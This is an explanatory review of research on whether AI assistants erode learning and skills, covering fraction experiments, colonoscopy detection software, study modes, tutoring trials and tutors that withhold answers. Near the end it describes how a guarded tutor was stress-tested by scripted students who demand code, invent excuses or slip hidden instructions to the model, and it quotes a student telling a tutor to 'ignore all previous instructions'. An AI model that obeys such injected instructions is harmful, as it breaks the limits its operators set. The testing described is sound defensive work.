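The participants practised on ten fraction problems and then solved six new ones alone. One group had no AI. Four groups had an assistant that followed the same rules. If someone wrote "help" or "I'm stuck", it described the next step in words, without giving any numbers from the problem. If they explicitly asked for the answer, it gave it at the first request, as instructed. The researchers had to write these rules carefully because the model otherwise tended to give complete answers that nobody had requested.

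The direct test of harm compares people who had only this assistant with people who had no AI. Those with the assistant solved 62% of the test problems, and those without AI solved 65%. Maier and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.51. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the assistant made no difference. For someone who would solve 65% of the problems after practising alone, the estimate implies about 60% after practising with the assistant, but anything from 44% to 74% would fit the data.

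The experiment detected no harm but didn't rule it out. The researchers had chosen a sample size to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, but the deficit in the better of the two earlier fraction experiments was only 0.20. With about 140 people in each group, the experiment had roughly an even chance of detecting an effect that small.

### Did the default protect people?

The results of these experiments seem to line up with how easily each assistant gave answers.

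| Experiment | What the assistant gave | Unaided score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions with pretest | Full answers on demand | 71% against 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Full answers on demand | 76% against 89% |
| Shen and Tamkin | Full code on demand | About 15 points lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Full answers on demand | 17% lower |
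| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Hints only | About the same |
| Maier and colleagues, assistant only | Hints, with answers on explicit request | 62% against 65%, no clear difference |

All four results with answers on demand show clear harm, while the two with hints do not. Maier and colleagues suggest their assistant's default may be the reason. Fewer than 40% of people who had only the assistant ever asked it for a full answer, whereas 61% of the AI users in the larger fraction experiment said getting answers was their main use. Having to ask explicitly may have been just enough to make people try the problem first.

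This is plausible, and it would be good news, because the default is easy to implement and takes nothing away from the user. But no group in the British experiment had an assistant that volunteered answers, so we can judge the default only by comparing this experiment with others, which differed in many other ways.

| | Liu and colleagues, fractions with pretest | Maier and colleagues, assistant only |
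|---|---|---|
| Warning about the test | ChatGPT would be missing "for some problems" | An unaided test would follow |
| Instructions on using AI | Encouraged people to use it | Said it would be available |
| Correct solution shown | After a wrong answer | After every problem |
| Test problems | One of three repeated from practice | All new |
| People who used the assistant | 88%, by their own account | 69%, from the chat records |

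Warning people about the test may matter most, because a student who knows that a closed-book exam is coming has more reason to practise than one who only expects the assistant to be unavailable at times. Participants in the British experiment knew before they started that the test would measure what they could do alone, which may explain their restraint. Most people who ask an assistant for help at work or at home face no such test.

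The last row of the table supports this explanation. Almost a third of the British group never used the assistant, compared with 12% of the American group. People who never sent a message couldn't find out how the assistant would reply, so its default is very unlikely to have kept them away. Of the British participants who did use it, 57% asked for a full answer at least once. This is much closer to the American figure, though asking once doesn't necessarily mean that someone mainly wanted answers.

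This default could also have had only a limited effect. In both experiments, a participant who typed "answer?" got the answer immediately. The default makes a difference only for people who write something vaguer, such as "help", and would have accepted a full solution if the assistant had offered one. No one has reported how many people in the American experiments fell into that group. If few did, the default can't explain much of the difference.

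The effects in the two experiments may not differ. The deficits were three and six percentage points, a gap well within the margin of error. The harmful effect of AI access is also not universal. Maier and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of programming studies, also by members of their team, in which AI made people more productive but had no significant effect on their learning. To find out whether the default protects anyone, researchers would have to randomize it, giving some people an assistant that volunteers answers and others one that waits for an explicit request, with the same instructions and the same test.

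### Feedback that changed how people used the assistant

Maier and colleagues did randomize two additions to the assistant. One was feedback on each person's use of AI. After every problem, participants received a short AI-written message about how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice, with a suggestion of something to notice about their understanding on the next problem. The messages never included advice to ask for less help. A chart placed the work on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant".

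The other addition was a reward in points, which had no cash value. A correct answer earned ten points if the participant had used no AI or asked only for guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. People outside the reward groups earned ten points for any correct answer, including a copied one.

| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Unaided score |
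|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with reward | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 10% | 64% |

To measure the feedback's effect, the researchers compared the two groups that received it with the two AI groups that did not. Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would offload an answer (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of a correct answer on the unaided test (odds ratio 1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). Both intervals range from a large benefit to practically none.

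Both results passed the 5% threshold, but only because the tests were one-sided, which means they looked for an effect only in the predicted direction. If there were no effect, the chance of a result this strong would be about 3% in each case. Two-sided tests would have doubled these figures to 5% and 6%, just above the threshold. The researchers committed to one-sided tests before collecting any data, so they didn't choose them afterward to make the results significant. The finding is promising but needs replication.

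The improvement also seems a little large for the amount of extra practice. Across the nine fraction problems that counted, people without feedback asked for about 1.5 full answers each, and people with feedback asked for about one, so feedback gave each person about half a problem's worth of extra practice. Yet unaided scores rose from about 60% to 66%, which is one more correct answer for every three people on a six-question test. The messages may also have helped in another way, such as by making people think harder about the problems they were already solving themselves, or luck may have exaggerated the gain.

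Judging from the chat records, the feedback seems to have done more to stop people from offloading repeatedly than to keep them from doing it the first time. About 38% of people who received only feedback asked for a full answer at some point, almost the same share as among people with the assistant alone. But after offloading one problem, people with feedback offloaded the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without it.

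Unlike some cognitive forcing, the feedback showed no sign of working better for people who enjoy effortful thinking. These people offloaded less and scored higher whether or not they got the feedback. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference between how much they and others benefited from it.

The reward did worse on both measures. It had no clear effect on answer offloading, and the people who received it solved slightly fewer test problems, though this too could be chance. Its one clear effect was that people used the assistant less for everything. They also reported more mental effort than people who got feedback. They lost no points for asking for guidance, so they had no reason to avoid it, but some may have decided it was safest to avoid the assistant altogether. If so, they gave up useful hints along with the answers. This is a reason not to treat less AI use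 as a success in itself.

### What the feedback implies for passive protection

These results don't fit well with a strict rule that passive protection beats active protection. The feedback started automatically, as an airbag does, but it worked only if people read it and then asked the assistant for something different, so it was more like a reminder to fasten a seat belt. Everyone who had an assistant already had the request-only default, a more passive measure, and the feedback still appeared to add some protection.

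The experiment suggests that reminders and defaults can be combined, as seat belts and airbags are, but it didn't compare the two, so it doesn't show that reminders are better. This reminder may have succeeded where television campaigns for seat belts failed because it arrived seconds after the behaviour, described what that person had just done, and came just before another problem on which they could act differently.

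However, the feedback had to hold people's attention for only ten problems in one session, with a test at the end. Over months of use, people might find ways around it, as most drivers did with seat-belt buzzers.

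## Evidence from assistants in everyday use

Most of the experiments on dependence lasted an hour or less. Hospitals and schools have used AI for months or years, long enough for a skill to fade or for people to tire of a protective setting. Their records are harder to interpret, because many other things change over that time.

### Colonoscopies with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the video and draws a box around anything that looks like one. The doctor doesn't have to ask for the box, so the software is a fairly passive protection against missing an adenoma. But doctors who get used to the box may search less carefully when it isn't there.

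In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known evidence that this happens. They used records from four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some examination dates but not others. Zhou (2025) summarizes the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years of experience. They found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months afterwards.

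The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Osmani also doubted that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

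The patient differences that Budzyń and colleagues measured are a less convincing explanation for the fall in detection. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have risen. Adjusting for such differences made the fall slightly larger. However, Zhou points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect detection.

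Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds*. In randomized trials the software raises detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the original 28.4% to about 34%. Perhaps the doctors' own searching got so much worse that the software couldn't make up for it, or perhaps something else, such as the workload, lowered detection both with and without AI.

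Budzyń and colleagues described the study as a way to generate hypotheses when they replied to several letters, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Van de Sande and colleagues argued that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole bowel lining. They recommended that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the AI turned off.

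A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
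|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After it was removed, they did about as well as they had at the start, once the researchers adjusted for some doctors having done more of the later examinations than others. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed, though the margin of error ranges from about 23% (a fall) to about 31% (a rise).

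The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian trial also did not count polyps under 5 mm, and the Polish doctors may have missed mostly growths of that size, since the number of advanced adenomas they found per examination did not fall. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it.

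A Japanese study followed 53 doctors for three years. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, while the others showed no significant change. But three years of practice could easily hide a small loss of skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. The case for lasting deskilling is therefore weak so far. A temporary drop in skill is more plausible, and it would still matter to a patient examined on a day without AI.

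### What workers and students say about themselves

In a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, while people with more confidence in themselves reported more. A survey of 299 students also found less reflection and critical thinking among those who trusted AI more and used it routinely.

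These correlations are what we would expect if AI made people think less, but they could easily have other causes. A student who dislikes thinking hard about coursework has more reason to use AI. A manager may trust an assistant with a routine email and think little about it because the email needs little thought.

Self-reports are another problem, because people are poor judges of their own learning. The high-school students who practised with an ordinary chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less. Neither survey tested anyone without AI, so neither can show that anyone lost a skill.

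### A guardrail with a button to remove it

Records of what people do are more reliable than what they report. In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, Kapoor, Denny and colleagues (2026) recorded how 885 students in a large introductory programming course in Australasia used a chatbot with a guardrail they could bypass. The students had three short tasks, such as writing a function that checks whether a number is prime. The chatbot, which sat next to the code editor, explained ideas and errors but refused to write code. Once students had started a chat, they could click a "See Solution" button to get a full solution with an explanation.

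Half of the students used the button at least once, and 14% used it on all three tasks. The table divides the students by their average mark in the course's supervised exams.

| Exam results | Never used the button | Used it on all three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest quarter | 48% | 19% |
| Second quarter | 46% | 16% |
| Third quarter | 49% | 12% |
| Strongest quarter | 58% | 9% |

The weakest students were about twice as likely as the strongest to use the button every time. Evans similarly found that the most dangerous drivers were the least likely to wear seat belts. But the weakest and strongest students differed mostly in repeated use. Nearly half of the weakest students never used the button, so the guardrail reached many of the people who probably needed practice most.

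The exam marks can't show whether the button harmed anyone's learning. Weaker students may have used it because they were stuck, and three small tasks could hardly have changed their marks for the whole course. Kapoor and colleagues also had no comparison group using a stricter or an ordinary chatbot.

The course also made using the button unusually acceptable. The instructors demonstrated it in a lecture, told students they were welcome to use the solutions, and promised no penalty. The three tasks were worth only 0.1% of the course grade. The chatbot didn't receive the problem description, which may have made its hints worse. Students might have used the button less if they had had a better tutor or had thought that looking at the solution was discouraged.

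Even with this encouragement, students used the button on only about a third of the tasks. Some said that solving the problem themselves was the point, and some called the button cheating even though the instructors had allowed it. Those who used it were often stuck or short of time. A few admitted that they lacked self-control, including one who wrote "don't give us the option to be lazy".

For 37 of the 440 students who used the button, the first click on at least one task came after they had solved it, often because they wanted to compare their code with another solution. Counting how often people remove a guardrail therefore overstates how often they skip the work.

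Time pressure is harder to judge. Students mentioned it as a reason, and the weakest quarter did about half of their work on the last day. But students who started on the last day were no more likely to use the button than those who started several days earlier.

### Study modes that users must choose

General-purpose assistants usually give full answers by default and make protection against dependence optional. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launched study mode in ChatGPT, learning mode in Claude and Guided Learning in Gemini. All three guide people through a problem with questions and hints, but at launch users had to select them.

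None of the companies appears to have published how many people use these modes or how many keep using them after the first week, so their overall benefit is hard to estimate.

The use of other learning software gives some reason for pessimism about whether students will use study modes. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites research showing that the median American user of Khan Academy, a free site for practising maths and other subjects, logs only a few hours a year. Better-off families also take up optional educational resources more often. A study mode is easier to try than a new website, but a student has to want harder work when an easier option is available in the same window.

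OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomized trial of study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. Two groups studied with slightly different versions of study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes. A third group used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI overviews turned off.

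In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the third group. That is a relative gain, so a score of 60 would become 69. In neuroscience, their scores were slightly higher, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI reports that technical and onboarding problems reduced the time some of them spent studying.

The microeconomics result is encouraging because it compares everyone offered study mode, including students who barely used it, with everyone who was not. But no group had ordinary ChatGPT, so the gain could have come from having a capable AI explain economics rather than from study mode's hints and questions. The trial also doesn't show how many students would have chosen study mode themselves, because the researchers chose it for them. OpenAI has since begun a study of nearly 20,000 Estonian students, using a new set of measures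 that tracks learners over several months.

### A tutor that students seldom asked

In the longest trial of a hint-giving tutor, students could not choose which software they used. The tutor was Khan Academy's Khanmigo, an AI that withholds answers and asks guiding questions. Oreopoulos and Low tested it for two years in mandatory daily remedial maths sessions at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In each school they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued with their usual remedial work, which often included other maths software but no AI tutor.

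The program raised maths scores by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, and by 0.08 in the second year. Many students left the remedial sessions as they improved. After adjustment for this, the estimated second-year gain for a full year of participation was 0.14. Khan emphasizes the 0.14 figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He founded Khan Academy, though the organization did not design or run the trial. All these figures measure the effect of the whole program, not Khanmigo's separate contribution.

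The AI assistant probably contributed little to the gains, because students rarely used it. In the second year, 96% of students sent it at least one message, but the median student sent none on two-thirds of the days they practised and contacted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The gains per hour were also close to what earlier research had found for Khan Academy without AI.

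When students did write to Khanmigo, they often gave it little to work with:

| Type of message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Short answer to the tutor's question, without explanation | 39% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 15% |
| Minimal reply or request for the answer | 13% |
| Unrelated to the maths | 9% |

A short answer, such as "6 × 8" to a question about area, may come from careful work, but few students explained their reasoning or asked about something they didn't understand. When Khanmigo asked one student about the rows and columns of a rectangle, the student replied in effect that it should just give the answer because there was no point in trying again.

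The trial also included an accidental test of a default. For most of the two years, students had to click to open Khanmigo. On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy changed it to open automatically soon after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to it, either in general or after mistakes. Those who wrote to it sent about as many messages as before.

This was only a before-and-after comparison, and many students had already spent months learning to ignore the tutor. A default that applied from the first day might have worked better. Still, the result fits the prediction that a default can give people a chance to think without making them take it. The window opened automatically, but students had to admit they were confused and write something.

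The compulsory sessions, by contrast, got students to practise on Khan Academy for an average of about 30 minutes a week, far more than people usually do voluntarily. The students didn't have to decide each day whether to practise, because the school had put it in the timetable.

Low use isn't unique to Khanmigo. The news site LA School Report describes another AI tutoring program in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. They were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions.

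### Tutors that start after a mistake

If students don't ask for help, the software can begin the conversation when they get something wrong. A British trial did this with LearnLM, a version of Google's AI trained for teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports results for 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools. The students answered multiple-choice maths questions on Eedi, a learning platform. When they got the first question on a topic wrong, some received a written hint and others entered a chat with a tutor. A human wrote the messages in some chats, while in others LearnLM drafted them and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the student saw it.

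| Help after a mistake | Correct on a second try | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65% | 56% |
| Human tutor | 91% | 61% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93% | 66% |

The last column is the better measure of learning, because students answered that question before getting any help with it. LearnLM led the human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Its ten-point lead over written hints is much more certain.

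The trial can't show how LearnLM would do alone. The tutors approved about three-quarters of its messages with little or no change. When they stepped in, they most often did so to adjust the pace before students became exasperated. One tutor described students who already had the right answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM kept asking them to explain it. People may switch off an unsupervised tutor that keeps questioning them in this way.

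Oreopoulos and Low add that the platform presented the tutor to students as human. A 14-year-old may find it harder to ignore a person than a chatbot, so the same software might get fewer replies if students knew an AI was writing the messages.

An American experiment has since tested an AI tutor that worked without a supervisor. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) recruited 400 adults online who couldn't turn a simple description of a fence into an equation. The participants practised on three problems, such as a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gap for a gate. After each attempt, one group chatted with the tutor, which withheld the answer and asked guiding questions. The other groups saw the correct equation, either alone or with an explanation, and in one of these groups the AI also explained each person's own mistake.

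People with the tutor corrected 64% of their errors during the chats. On later test questions similar to the practice problems, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had read explanations. They also found the session more interesting and less frustrating. The result is more persuasive because, before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people with the tutor would learn no more than those who read explanations.

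However, the session took nearly twice as long with the tutor. People who read explanations might have caught up if they had used the extra time to do more problems. The participants were also paid to finish, unlike students at home.

Research in the Tennessee district found a smaller effect. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found the most encouraging results on a delayed test when the AI was part of the practice routine. The gains were only marginally significant and mostly limited to material students had practised.

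Together these results suggest that when a tutor starts may matter more than whether it starts automatically. Khanmigo's window opened when the page loaded, before the student had a reason to want help. The tutors in the other two studies started just after the student had made a mistake and could try to fix it. But no trial has compared the two timings directly, and the studies differed in many other ways.

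### Leaving for another assistant

Students whose AI tutor withholds answers may switch to one that doesn't. Kapoor and colleagues gave this as a reason to study a guardrail that students could remove, since a university can't see what they do in ChatGPT. Neither their study nor the Tennessee trial recorded outside use, so there is little direct evidence of how often students switch, although this is one of the most common objections to guardrails.

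The closest figures come from the pilot studies by Shen and Tamkin, in which between a quarter and about a third of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. They had no assistant at all, so they had more reason to look for help elsewhere than a student with a helpful tutor. But they had to break explicit instructions to do it, and a student doing homework may not have been given any.

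The setting probably matters too. The hint-giving tutor that prevented harm in the high-school experiment ran in classrooms, where a teacher might notice a student using another chatbot. The same tutor could protect students much less at home, where they can more easily switch to another chatbot unnoticed.

A solution button may reduce switching to other assistants, but it also makes answers easier to get. In the programming course, students used it on about 32% of the tasks. Assuming they did not also look for answers elsewhere, removing the button would have reduced copying only if they had then gone to another assistant on less than 32% of the tasks. If most of those who used the button would have done so anyway, removing it would have achieved little, and they would have lost the explanation that came with each solution. But many would have tried the problem themselves if most had used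 the button only because they were curious or tired.

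## Default settings that could protect reasoning

The chatbot in the programming course withheld solutions until a student clicked a button. Its designers could have chosen a different default, such as asking for the student's own code first or giving less help to students who had already written similar functions. The table lists six possible defaults for an AI assistant.

| Default | Harm it mainly targets | User it suits least | Evidence so far |
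|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers only on explicit request | Failing to acquire a skill | Someone who wants a finished result but words the request vaguely | Used in one experiment, but not compared with an assistant that volunteers answers |
| Hints before any solution | Failing to acquire a skill | Someone who has been stuck for a long time | Tested in classrooms as a fixed restriction |
| The user's own attempt first | Over-reliance and failing to acquire a skill | A complete beginner with nothing to attempt | Tested against wrong advice, with mixed results |
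| Uncertainty shown at the claim it concerns | Over-reliance | Someone with no way to check the claim | Tested for doubt about whole answers |
| Help that shrinks as skill grows | Failing to acquire a skill and deskilling | An expert who wants routine work done | One AI tutor, tested on simulated students only |
| Automatic summaries of how much work the user handed over | Deskilling and failing to acquire a skill | Someone who delegates on purpose | Feedback after each problem tested once; longer-term summaries are a proposal |

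When a student types "answer?", a request-only assistant gives the answer at once, while a hints-first assistant gives at least one hint before it.

### The same fractions request under three defaults

Suppose a student pastes in 5/6 − 1/3 and adds only the word "help". The replies below are invented, but the request-only ones follow the rules Maier and colleagues gave their assistant.

| Default | Reply to "help" | What the student still has to do | Reply to "just give me the answer" |
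|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-first | "1/2. One third is two sixths, and 5/6 − 2/6 = 3/6." | Copy it | "1/2" |
| Request-only | "Give both fractions the same denominator before you subtract." | Rewrite 1/3 in sixths, subtract and simplify | "1/2" |
| Attempt-first | "What have you got so far?" | Choose a method and try it | "Type your own answer, even a guess, and then I'll show you mine." |

The request-only reply leaves the student most of the arithmetic but removes the need to realize that the denominators have to match. The attempt-first reply leaves that step to the student. If the student types 4/3, the assistant can help them find what went wrong. A request-only assistant may never see the mistake, because the student has not had to show any work.

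Of the three defaults, only attempt-first requires anything more from users who demand the answer outright, and even they can get past it by typing "1". It is also the most annoying of the three for a carpenter who needs a measurement to cut a shelf, because he has to make up a guess before he can get it.

### When questions stop helping

A hint or a question can be enough for a briefly stuck student, but repeated questions may not help one who stays stuck. In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,260 sessions in which American university students planned solutions to chemistry problems. The AI tutor asked questions and gave hints but had instructions never to solve the problem. The researchers identified 6,630 messages in which a student made a conceptual error, expressed uncertainty or asked for help.

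The odds that a student's next reply would be completely correct fell by about 13% with each further message the student remained stuck. A student who started with a 40% chance of recovering would have about a 25% chance after five more such messages. Questions were most useful when a student first got stuck. After one of the tutor's scripted questions failed, students recovered 28% of the time when the tutor repeated the question and 40% of the time when the tutor addressed their error instead. Many of the students who left early had answered a series of conceptual questions and never reached the calculation.

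These are correlations from ordinary use, and harder problems would keep students stuck for longer whatever the tutor did. Still, they support Ahtisham and colleagues' recommendation that a tutor start with questions, then give feedback on the specific error and, if necessary, show a worked step. A tutor that defaults to hints without escalating in this way could leave the weakest students with the least help.

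Asking for the user's own reasoning first also has a drawback. *From Answer Givers to Design Mentors* (Ahn, Bach and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 chart designers' conversations with human experts and with ChatGPT. The experts got designers to explain their reasoning 15 times, while ChatGPT never did. The researchers then instructed a chatbot to ask about a designer's goals before offering hints, and had 24 people try both this chatbot and an ordinary one on their own charts.

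People found the mentor more engaging and better for thinking about design, though it took more effort. Those still exploring or developing a chart strongly preferred it, but some who were evaluating a design wanted direct answers. This suggests that the stage of the work matters, since someone exploring ideas still has many decisions to make, while someone checking a design may have only one question. The study didn't test whether anyone designed better charts alone afterwards.

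### Marking doubt and keeping track of help

An assistant could mark uncertainty at the specific claim it concerns. In a paragraph about a drug, for example, it could flag only the dose, so a nurse would know which number to look up. References don't show which claims are uncertain, and Ghosh and colleagues point out that they can give the impression that someone has already done the checking. The main risk of marking uncertainty is that people may trust unmarked claims too much, so an error the assistant fails to mark could do more harm than it would in an answer with no marks.

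Teachers have long given less help as a learner's skill grows. A master does the hardest parts of the work at first and gradually hands them over to the apprentice. An assistant could do the same by default, but it would have to keep a record of what each person can do. That record would raise privacy concerns and could be wrong. The assistant would also give the least help to the people who know the most. An accountant who has written thousands of spreadsheet formulas would get only a hint when she wanted the next one written for her. This default therefore makes sense only for people who have said they want to learn or keep a skill.

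A Friday summary could tell a student that they had asked for 14 full answers and six hints that week. Maier and colleagues' feedback seemed to reduce answer offloading, but it arrived just before another problem, whereas a Friday summary would arrive after the student had handed in the homework. A lasting record of delegation could also end up with a teacher or manager, and people who feared that might move their questions to a private account. Someone who had deliberately handed over a task such as formatting footnotes would only be reminded of a decision they were happy with.

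### Instructions, training and outside checks

The easiest way to build a default is to write it into the system instructions, the text a model receives before the conversation starts. To see how much instructions matter, Ahtisham and colleagues took 150 moments when chemistry students were stuck and generated replies from AI tutors with different instructions. A tutor without special instructions gave the answer directly in 51% of its replies. One told not to give direct answers asked a follow-up question every time. The chemistry tutor's own longer instructions produced replies that varied more with the context.

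A short instruction can stop an assistant from volunteering answers, though the assistant may then only ask questions. It is less certain whether the instruction will hold against a frustrated student. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an algebra tutor told to give only hints should keep guiding a student who tells it to ignore all previous instructions, but OpenAI also states that its production models do not yet fully follow the document.

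Companies can also train a default into the model by rewarding the replies they want. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest making users' critical thinking one of several rewards. This default would apply even where developers had written no instructions. Deciding what to reward is difficult. If a company rewards replies that contain questions, for example, the model may learn to ask questions that teach users nothing.

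*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a long document about how Claude should behave. Anthropic uses it in training and says it directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. A school also can't easily change what a company has trained into a model.

The remaining option is to have a separate program decide how much help the model may give or check each reply before the user sees it. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor of this kind that Pisan built for two university programming courses. Pisan argues that instructions alone are unreliable because the model must be warm and accurate without revealing the answer, and these goals conflict when a student pushes for it.

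### A ladder of help with a limit

Pisan's tutor divides help into eight steps, from encouragement to a full solution. The steps are for programming, but they adapt easily to fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3.

| Step | Help allowed in Pisan's tutor | A fractions equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Encouragement | "This is a tricky one. Keep going." |
| 1 | Restating the problem | "You need to take one third away from five sixths." |
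| 2 | Pointing to the relevant concept | "Look at your notes on common denominators." |
| 3 | A leading question about the next step | "How many sixths make one third?" |
| 4 | The approach in words, without code | "Rewrite the third in sixths, then subtract." |
| 5 | A worked example of a different problem | "3/4 − 1/2 = 3/4 − 2/4 = 1/4" |
| 6 | An outline with the key lines blank | "5/6 − ?/6 = ?/6" |
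| 7 | The full solution | "5/6 − 2/6 = 3/6 = 1/2" |

Before each reply, an ordinary program uses the student's record to set the highest level of help the tutor may give. The stronger the record, the lower the limit and the more the student has to work out alone. If a question involves several skills, the limit is based on the student's weakest one. During an exam, the limit drops almost to zero. At other times, instructors can raise it to allow full solutions, but students can't.

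The program receives only a few labels from a separate classifier, such as which skill the question involves and whether the message includes code, and never reads the message itself. A student therefore can't get a higher limit by claiming that a teaching assistant gave permission to see the answer. A student with a good reason for wanting the answer can't explain it either, which is one reason to give the instructor an override.

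After the model drafts a reply, another program removes any solution code it finds. On risky turns, a second AI model compares the draft with the limit and can send it back for revision. This second model doesn't see the student's message, so the student can't persuade it directly.

Pisan tested the tutor on scripted students. One was honestly stuck, one kept demanding the code, one invented excuses, and one tried to slip hidden instructions to the model. In the first run, the tutor stayed within its limit on about 77% of turns, a figure Pisan reached after correcting a measurement error. The checking model also sent back 43% of the replies to honest questions about code.

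Many of those rejections happened because the limit was too low. A student who understands loops well may still be unable to find the mistake in one, but the record covered only their understanding of loops. Pisan raised the minimum for questions about a student's own code to step 4. Some later failures were harder to spot, such as when the tutor gave no code but told the student exactly which symbol was wrong.

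By the final run, the tutor stayed within its limit on every turn, and the checking model sent back none of the honest help. This is encouraging but weak evidence of reliability, because each run had about two dozen turns, and a tutor that broke its limit on one turn in ten would still get through 24 turns without a failure about 8% of the time. Pisan had also adjusted the tutor after seeing it fail with these scripted students, and real students will try other things. Since no real students took part, the test can't show whether the ladder helps anyone learn.

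Pisan treats refusing too much as a failure because students can switch to another chatbot. The aim is to make the tutor the easiest place to get help, even though students can get answers more easily elsewhere.

### Critical AI feedback

Chalkidis and Søgaard want general-purpose assistants to do some of this too. They propose "critical AI feedback", in which the assistant occasionally gets the user to pay attention to the conversation, contribute to the work and reflect on the result. They illustrate it with three toy examples using DeepSeek V3.2. When a user asked for a recipe, the model normally wrote a long answer straight away. With an added instruction to protect the user's cognitive abilities and "foster a dialogue with questions rather than providing long answers", it asked the user questions about the meal instead.

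The examples show that the behaviour is easy to produce, but not that it protects anyone's thinking, and Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that researchers still have to test this. Many questions only collect information. "What's in your fridge?" may lead to a better dinner, but the user only has to look. "How many sixths make one third?" makes the student work out something that the assistant could have worked out. Only the second kind of question does much to protect reasoning, but people in a hurry will also resent it most.

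Chalkidis and Søgaard also propose encouraging breaks from the assistant. It could suggest one after a set time, or enforce a quota and shut down. They note that free plans already cut people off for hours, though for financial reasons. They expect people who are addicted to ignore suggestions, the way many smokers ignore the warnings on cigarettes.

A time quota may be a reasonable way to curb compulsive use, but it protects skills poorly. A student can copy five answers in two minutes and stay far below the limit, while another who spends two hours working through hints gets cut off.

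Chalkidis and Søgaard propose public information campaigns to counter the hype about AI by explaining the dangers of relying on it too much, sharing private information, and using it for medical or legal advice. Such campaigns might build support for better defaults, but television messages failed to raise seat-belt use, which suggests that campaigns won't do much for a student at 10 p.m. with homework due in the morning. Chalkidis and Søgaard don't expect campaigns to be enough either, and argue that regulation is necessary.

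### Why companies have little incentive to act

An assistant that asks users for more effort may lose them to one that doesn't, and an assistant that tells people to take a break reduces its own traffic. Chalkidis and Søgaard think these commercial pressures help explain why AI companies have put much more work into preventing harms such as hate speech than into preventing deskilling. Laws already cover many of the risks that companies prioritize, and customers notice an offensive reply at once. Deskilling takes months to appear, and a company can't detect it in any single reply.

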